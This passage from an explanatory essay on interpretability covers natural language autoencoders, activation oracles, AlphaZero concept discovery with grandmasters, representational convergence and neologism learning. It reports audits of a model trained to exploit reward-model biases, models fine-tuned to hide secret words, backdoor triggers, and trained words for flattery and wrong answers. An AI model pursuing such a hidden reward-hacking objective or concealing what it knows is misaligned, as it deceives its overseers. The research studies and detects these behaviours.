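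In an earlier version of the game, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching those documents. Its dictionary had a clear feature for reward-model bias only when it had been trained on text about that bias.

For the new comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on general data that excluded those documents. Anthropic reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder found the cause 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without this autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected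 them. The natural language autoencoder described a habit as an instance of a known reward-model bias, and sometimes named the Oxford study.

An open vocabulary helps here because the verbalizer can combine familiar words into a phrase that has no entry in a dictionary. But the verbalizer also had the advantage of starting as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out this hidden knowledge.

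The advantage was also limited. Agents with the natural language autoencoder still failed at least 85% of the time without the training data, and they did not find significantly more of the odd habits. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, a text search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

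### Information that may have no words

Some of the information in an activation may be "unverbalizable": the model cannot express it in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even though other techniques can detect it in the activations. The researchers do not know how much this limits their method, although it did not seem to hinder their audits.

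An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this could be Been Kim's M minus H (what machines know and humans don't), detail that didn't fit into the text, or noise. The unexplained share also doesn't measure how much important information is missing, because rare cases barely affect an average.

Natural language autoencoders might reach information that sparse autoencoders and linear probes miss, because a verbalizer isn't limited to linear directions. The same flexibility means the verbalizer might also add inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

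### Reading the activation or reading the text

Related systems called activation oracles answer questions about activations. One experiment in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained to hint at the word "tree" without saying it, as in the game Taboo. An oracle that read the model's activations revealed the word.

The person questioning an oracle supplies part of the vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording could shift scores by about 10%. They give more weight to an unprompted explanation, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests an answer.

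An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text, without revealing anything about how the subject model processed it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed how serious the problem is for earlier methods. They tested two methods on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. The better one, a verbalizer trained to answer questions, averaged 64% on a Llama model, the same as the Llama model averaged when it read the original text without any activations. On a second model, Ministral, reading the text did better, at 68% compared with 61%.

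Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations. On most of the questions, answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as the verbalizer's. The benchmark therefore couldn't distinguish a verbalizer that explained the subject model from one that only recovered that model's input.

They also tested whether verbalizers report the subject model's knowledge or their own. They taught a subject model the favourite foods, sports and home countries of invented people. Verbalizers that had not learned these facts scored zero on every question. When only the verbalizer had learned them, it still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, although the subject model's activations could not have contained it.

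These experiments used small models and did not include natural language autoencoders. But the concern also applies to these autoencoders, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model and shares its knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their quantitative tests. They use the tests to compare autoencoders with one another and do not claim that the tests require access to activations.

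### Identifying an activation without describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld raised the more general objection that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation. A library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents, and a false description can likewise identify an activation if the reconstructor has learned what the description stands for. They contrast this with suppressing a model's feature for Texas and inserting one for California, after which the model names Sacramento instead of Austin as the state capital. That test could have refuted the explanation, because the model's answer did not depend on how well the explanation was written.

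Denamganaï used the released Qwen autoencoder to measure the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. The test used the reconstructor to turn each candidate explanation into an activation, then selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. It selected the explanation of the right activation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in each explanation, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The test selected the original over the altered version only 60.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

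The reconstructed activation pointed about 22 degrees away from the real one. Making one claim false increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while substituting an explanation from another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, far more than the false claim did. The loss therefore provides almost no pressure to choose "trademark" over "copyright".

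The 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance. The test also assumes that the original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that about 93% of the claims from the same released autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another. This would push the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor could recognise true claims. The small angles are better evidence, because they show how little a single claim affects the loss, whether or not the original was true.

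### Words that models had learned to hide

Experiments with hidden words offer a partial answer to the critics. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The twelve were three versions of each of four open models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They used the autoencoders Anthropic had released for the original models, without retraining them.

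The three versions of each model received the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. At positions where the text was identical, the explanations included a version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time.

Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions. The difference must have come from something in the activations that the fine-tuning had changed. Torrielli and colleagues therefore showed that these verbalizers can report information that is not in the input, which Li's experiments had called into question.

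The result answers Šekrst and Geld less well. An explanation that contains "ship" shows that the activation carries information about ships, but not whether the model is hiding the word, preparing a hint or merely associating it with the conversation. The secrets were also common English nouns, which the verbalizers could already name.

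## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In chess, researchers can look for concepts that have no name yet and test them without putting them into words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself and plays far better than any person, so it may use concepts that human players don't know. Centuries of recorded games also show researchers roughly what people already know.

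### The search for known concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked in AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players already had. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves. They then trained linear probes to predict each number from the network's activations, using positions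 from 100,000 human games.

Many of the probes worked well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In the 2021 preprint, the probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variance. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish has separate code that follows exchanges of pieces to the end, so its formula doesn't have to account for them. AlphaZero's network apparently does, so the probe found a concept close to Stockfish's but not the same.

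Like TCAV, the probes could find only concepts that people supplied. Their accuracy typically levelled off about halfway through the network's 20 layers, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing features that weren't on the list of concepts. The researchers also split the activations into factors without using labels, but could not explain most of the factors in the later layers.

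Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different chess network. Probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones, which the researchers describe as drifting towards "alien" representations. Low probe accuracy is weak evidence of such a drift, because the deeper layers may have discarded a human concept after using it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

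### Separating good lines of play from worse ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint October 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of concepts. For a given position, they took the line of play AlphaZero chooses and another that its search rates as clearly worse, then looked for a direction in activation space that separates the two.

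Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the worse one. The program finds the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the entries to zero, so the concept depends on only a few parts of the activation. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

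As published, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros meets every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. A working version must also require some minimum difference between the lines. The invented example below uses a minimum of 1 and activations with only three entries.

| Move | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, −1) |
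| 2 | (1, 5, 3) | (2, 3, 2) | (−1, 2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 6, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |

If v = (a, b, c), the first two moves require a + 2b − c ≥ 1 and −a + 2b + c ≥ 1. Adding these gives 4b ≥ 2, so b must be at least 0.5. The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which also works for the third move, so the second entry alone separates the two lines.

One of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384 entries, so many possible vectors satisfy the constraints from a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore add worse lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves, and each adds its own constraints.

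They also took the starting positions from AlphaZero's own games, keeping those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. (Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and a player rated 75 points above an opponent should score about 61% against them.) If a concept explains such a disagreement, AlphaZero probably learned it late in training.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In a later layer that feeds into the choice of move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 5% and 3% are modest, but a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games doesn't seem to explain them,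 because the raw positions covered 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This search produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The first filter keeps a concept only if another network can learn it from examples. These examples, called prototypes, are other positions where, at every move, AlphaZero's preferred line scores at least as high along v as a worse line.

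The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It has to know chess but not the concept, which the researchers check by counting how often it agrees with the finished program, the teacher:

overlap = (test positions where student and teacher rate the same move highest) / (all test positions)

They choose the latest version with an overlap below 0.2. They then train it on some of the prototypes to minimise

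Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

where πₜ(x) and πₛ(x) are the teacher's and the student's policies for position x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Finally, they measure the overlap again on prototypes that the student has not seen.

As a control, a second student learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, because almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help. Students taught with the prototypes improved faster on the concept. They also improved more on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes taught some general chess. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student's play in the concept's positions was as good as that of AlphaZero versions trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

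This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to their rule for choosing the student. Some concepts may therefore have dropped out because no saved version of AlphaZero was a suitable student, not because they were hard to teach.

The second filter compares the concept with human play. Let uʰ₁, uʰ₂ and so on be directions that describe the activations from grandmasters' games, and uᵃ₁, uᵃ₂ and so on the equivalent for AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

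min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuʰᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵃᵢ‖²

with both sums running over the same number of directions, k. The first term is the part of v that the human directions can't rebuild, and the second is the part that AlphaZero's can't. If these are 0.30 and 0.24, the score is 0.06. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every k that the researchers try.

This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The second filter is fairly lenient, since any positive score passes. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage.

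### A queen retreat and a provoked pawn

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to White's first row with Qc1, then regroups the pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

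At every move, both here and in the concept's other prototypes, the vector for this concept scores AlphaZero's plan at least as high as a worse plan. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Players have long known that they can switch from one side of the board to the other, but doing so here, with an attack apparently under way, seems unfamiliar. Players can't learn from the phrase how to recognise such a position.

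In a puzzle for another concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. Black drives it away with a pawn move to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen (worth 9 points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together) and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6.

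In a second puzzle for the same concept, the plan starts with a quiet queen move and leads to a pawn advance in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They built a graph linking the concept to ones people had already labelled, and found connections to "space" and "recapture". These labels fit the puzzles, but they would also fit many ordinary positions.

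### The study with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess that summarises the preprint, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero because he had co-authored McGrath's study and analysed the program's games for it.

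Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They solved a first set of puzzles, 12 or 16 in all.
2. They studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved a new set of puzzles for the same concepts.

The published total of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster evidently includes the first set twice. Nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or gave them a description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

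| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which doesn't match its counts. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one move "something new". They also found the positions "very complicated", and one described a plan as "not natural" but explained why it was useful.

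The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that error is too small to be consistent with their own results. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and the least scattered set that fits (five gains of 2, three gains of 1 and two losses of 1) has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A cruder check gives a similar result. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve about 5% of the time.

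### No control group

Some improvement is therefore likely, but its cause is unclear because the study describes no control group. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, and none studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions. The experiment with network students did include a comparison using lines for unrelated positions.

Practice alone might account for part of the gain. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player may realise that the obvious move is usually wrong and start looking for stranger ones. This is plausible because the researchers chose positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero had disagreed. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but argue that players at this level routinely look for unobvious ideas and so are harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but these players may still learn how often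 such ideas are correct in this particular test.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase, so they could not save the easy ones for the end. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also raises doubt about whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts at all. Players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss one critical move in a long variation. The bishop detour fits this account. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and whether it works here depends on a queen sacrifice several moves later. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in such positions is that it calculates better. Schut and colleagues make a similar conjecture,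 that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant and how it combines ideas. They count new connections between existing concepts as part of the knowledge unique to the machine.

An experiment with a simpler task shows how a control group can help. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to choose routes through networks of links that won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Each group had five generations, and everyone after the first generation learned by copying a player from the previous one. In 15 of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

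Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. It reached people in all 15 mixed groups, and in nine of them, players in every later generation still used it. Between 30% and 50% of people in the later generations of the mixed groups described it when asked how they had played, although nobody passed these descriptions on. They had learned the strategy by watching moves and put it into words afterwards.

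This is strong evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy from examples alone. It doesn't show that the grandmasters did so, because the chess concepts, unlike "accept early losses", aren't easy to express once somebody has seen them.

### Testing a concept before it has a name

In most methods that use labels, a scorer can grade a label only after somebody has written one. The grandmaster study's design would solve this problem if it included a control group. Its evidence for a concept is that studying some of the concept's examples helps a player with others. Nobody has to describe what the examples share, and the researchers' vague phrases about manoeuvres and weaknesses don't affect the result.

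A successful lesson doesn't show what the player learned. A grandmaster who improves may have grasped the concept that the vector v represents, learned a simpler idea that happens to work in the same positions, or just become more willing to retreat the queen. Researchers could investigate this by teaching players one concept and testing them on both that concept and another. If v picks out something specific, players should improve more on the concept they studied.

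Such a test would also show whether the vectors are needed. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection, cites earlier research reporting that human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. They did so without anyone extracting concepts from the network. Grandmasters might learn as much from surprising AlphaZero games chosen without any vectors.

Teaching a network is also an imperfect guide to teaching people. The student in the first filter is an earlier version of the teacher, with the same architecture and kind of training. It might easily learn something that no person could, or fail to learn something that a grandmaster would recognise at once. A concept that can't effectively be translated for people could pass both filters and then fail in the last phase, where its failure would look the same as one caused by badly chosen puzzles.

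### What people still chose

Schut and colleagues decided what form a concept could take, though they didn't give the program a list of chess concepts. A concept had to be a single direction in one layer, with few non-zero entries, and it had to explain a whole plan by itself. They justify assuming linearity by citing the many concepts that linear methods have found in other networks. They accept that they may have missed non-linear concepts and that a plan may involve several concepts at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares good and bad lines of play, but learns a dictionary of features from them. It uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero.

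The choice of worse lines matters as much as the choice of positions. A vector describes how AlphaZero's plan differs from particular alternatives, so different alternatives could produce a different concept. The method also excludes pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally. This removes arbitrary choices, but it could also remove a concept that affects style of play without changing the expected result.

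The novelty filter uses a sample of grandmasters' games to represent everything people know about chess. Players know many ideas that rarely appear in games, because competent opponents prevent them or because they are too risky to try in a tournament, and the filter could count such ideas as new. Schut and colleagues point out that people try to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero's training rewards the best move. Some of the difference between AlphaZero's games and the grandmasters' may therefore reflect different aims. Lomasov and colleagues add that the analysis covered only standard chess positions, so it is unknown whether the concepts would carry over to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

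Schut and colleagues chose chess, where AlphaZero's moves can serve as the answer key. AlphaZero's strength is well established, and anyone who doubts a move can play out the alternatives with another engine. A model that reads medical scans or writes essays has no equivalent record of wins, and a person who learns to agree with it may only be learning its mistakes. Grandmasters are also used to learning from unexplained positions, because chess coaches often teach that way. The researchers relied on that skill instead of describing the concepts, and they expect that people in other fields may need new language to learn a machine's concepts.

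## New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts through examples because they had no words for them. Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words, in the position paper where they warned about the "sentiment neuron". They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they treat interpretability as a problem of communication. A neologism, or new word, could name either a human concept for a model to learn or a machine concept for people to learn.

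### The case for new words

A useful word is neither too exact nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the precise arrangement of chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues compare overly exact words to a complete account of a network's arithmetic, and overly general ones to tests that look only at its outputs. People can also combine "house" with other words to form "houseboat" and "courthouse", and they could likewise use a word for a machine concept in an ordinary request.

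A new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. They expect new words to succeed for concepts in this range. If a concept were well outside it, people could name the concept but would still understand little about it.

Hewitt and colleagues also claim that new words reduce the confirmation bias that a name like "sentiment neuron" can cause. A label such as sentiment_M, with M for machine, reminds researchers that the concept probably differs from the human one in ways they haven't found. This is plausible, but they don't test it. An experiment could show two groups of researchers the same neuron, called "sentiment" in one group and by an invented name in the other, and count how many in each group look for cases where the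 neuron doesn't match the human concept. The label sentiment_M may help less than an invented name, since it still contains the familiar word.

### Converging representations

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as models grow. Early language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and later ones write poetry and code, so the overlap seems to have grown already. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. If human concepts also approximate that reality, they should end up close to the machines' concepts.

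Part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact of model size, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider models have longer activations, which can look similar by chance. Deeper models have more layers, and studies usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which text, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and c is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

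max[(s − c) / (1 − c), 0]

A score of 0.6 with a chance level of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 pictures with accompanying text. One common measure compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

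*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the other is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length, and the score is the proportion of links two models share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with capability, so the convergence is not confined to close neighbours.

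They then gave a shared link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are d₁ and d₂, after adjustment for each model's overall scale, the weight is

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

The smaller t is, the more closely the lengths must agree. When Junwon You and colleagues reduced t from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened. But at such small values of t, two models could roughly agree on every distance and still score poorly. If one length is 1.5 times the other, the weight is 0.67 at t = 1 and practically zero at t = 0.01. Even a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37 at t = 0.01.

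Models may also share a pattern without sharing a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis risks treating spurious correlation as representation, and suggests that a stronger version would need to examine how models use their representations in tasks.

These studies compare models with each other rather than with people, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two models could converge on a distinction that people lack. They still expect substantial overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from human writing.

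Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the gap will close. First, changing a single, apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and nobody can explain why in human terms. Second, machines are becoming better than people at some tasks, which should widen the gap. But a machine can outperform people without using different concepts. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than anyone, but it uses a method that people designed.

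### Longer descriptions in ordinary English

A second objection to new words is that existing words are enough. People often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions, and natural language autoencoders show how much information about an activation a few paragraphs of English can carry. It is also hard to see how anyone could understand a concept they couldn't describe.

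Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue instead that communication would suffer, as it would if people had to explain what a house was every time they mentioned one. This is a much weaker claim than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. It still matters in practice, because people can't easily reason with a concept that takes several pages to state.

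An argument by Pierucci and colleagues seems to show more: if a network could be in infinitely many internal states, some sets of those states would have no description. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. But a theorem of Cantor's implies that there would be more sets of states than there are whole numbers.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, and any set of those states can in principle be described by listing its members. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of those states, and picking out one set can take 1,024 yes-or-no answers, one for each state. For a full-sized network, the list would be far too long to write.

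But most of these sets are arbitrary, and Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that a network uses them. Any distinction a network computes has a finite description in the network's code and weights. New words wouldn't remove the mathematical limit either, because a language with more words still has only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. The argument therefore supports Hewitt's point about length, but it doesn't show that trained models have concepts that language can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiment.

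### A complete low-level map

Other researchers would avoid the problem of vocabulary by working out a network's exact mechanisms. In principle, a complete description of these mechanisms would consist only of numbers and operations, so it would contain no misleading words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that one such explanation always exists, because a record of every step the network takes on an input is a formal proof that the input produces the network's output. Researchers can also observe a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, which biologists can't do with a brain.

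Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it. The comparison is a little unfair to the map's supporters, who have far better measurements than the biologists. A stronger reply is that anyone with a copy of a model can already produce the complete record, and it hasn't given the map's supporters the understanding they want. The record for one input also doesn't explain what the network will do with the next. For a general explanation, somebody has to group the operations and have a vocabulary to describe what each group does.

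### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

New words would not help if people could not learn the concepts behind them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concept" for untranslatable concepts that matter to a model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A person might call the feature "expectation violation", but it may represent something more specific. Researchers could locate such a feature and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents.

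Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the hope that such cases are rare or unimportant as the "principle of explanatory optimism". In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the intelligence falls within some class of "explanatory complexity". In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class or argue for either form, but invite others to formalise and prove the principle.

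Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that every sufficiently capable system learns from concepts that every such system could learn. Explanatory optimism requires only that concepts be learnable, as a foreigner can learn what the Korean word *jeong* means, so it doesn't depend on systems converging on the same concepts.

The principle is based on an analogy with universal computers, any of which can simulate any other. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it, which weakens the analogy. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every calculation in a network's record and still have no idea why the network gave that answer.

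Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also require the explanation to be fairly short. They suggest its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. An explanation could meet this condition and still be too long for anyone to read. If the length grew as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.9, a network with a billion parameters could need an explanation about 126 million symbols long.

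They argue that interpretability needs some version of the principle, since researchers could make little progress if most of a model's concepts were alien. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true. Even if the weak form held, the small part of a model's behaviour that people couldn't understand might include the part that a safety check was meant to catch.

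### Training a new word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) puts the proposal into practice. The researchers add one new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

The main experiments used a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. The researchers added a request of the form "Give me a ___ answer" to each of 700 questions, filling the gap with the new word. They paired a preferred answer that showed the concept, such as a single-sentence answer, with a rejected answer in Gemma's usual style. Three samples per question gave 2,100 training examples.

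Let a be the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and let r be the same for the rejected answer. In standard form, training adjusts the embedding to minimise the average of

L = −log σ(β(a − r)) − log σ(βa)

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. (The published formula has a plus sign where the standard form requires a minus, apparently a misprint.) The first term rewards the embedding for favouring the preferred answer over the rejected one. The second rewards it for making the preferred answer more likely in absolute terms, so training can't succeed just by making the rejected answer less likely.

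At the start, a and r are both 0 and the loss is about 1.39. Suppose β is 1 and training makes the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely (a = 2) and the rejected answer 0.37 times as likely (r = −1). The loss then falls to about 0.18.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. In one version, Gemma listed synonyms. In another, it answered 12 questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction. To check these answers, the researchers put the synonym or instruction into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect on Gemma's behaviour. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the target effect that each version reproduces:

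(result − Gemma's usual result) / (training data's result − Gemma's usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, a reduction of 41.0, so the score is 41.0/41.7, or 98%.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
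| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words work as controls, but they are less flexible than ordinary words when Gemma has been trained on them in only one form of request. Across five of the concepts, words trained this way scored 101% in the familiar request, 75% on average when the researchers varied the phrasing, and 52% in requests that combined two new words. Training with 16 differently worded requests raised the last two scores to 96% and 76%. This supports the claim that new words can be used in ordinary language if the model learns them in varied sentences.

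A larger model may not need a trained embedding. When the researchers defined a new word by putting ten examples in the prompt, Gemma averaged 46% on the five concepts, while Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 96%.

The 83% for long descriptions is harder to interpret, because it doesn't depend only on Gemma's ability to describe the word. Gemini had access to Gemma's answers to the questions as well as its reports about the word. Gemma's answers about the flattery word, for instance, often flattered the questioner. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini also picked up Gemma's frequent use of "like" from its answers. Some of the descriptions may therefore be Gemini's own account of how Gemma behaved.

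### The word "lack"

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. The reply contained a made-up etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack".

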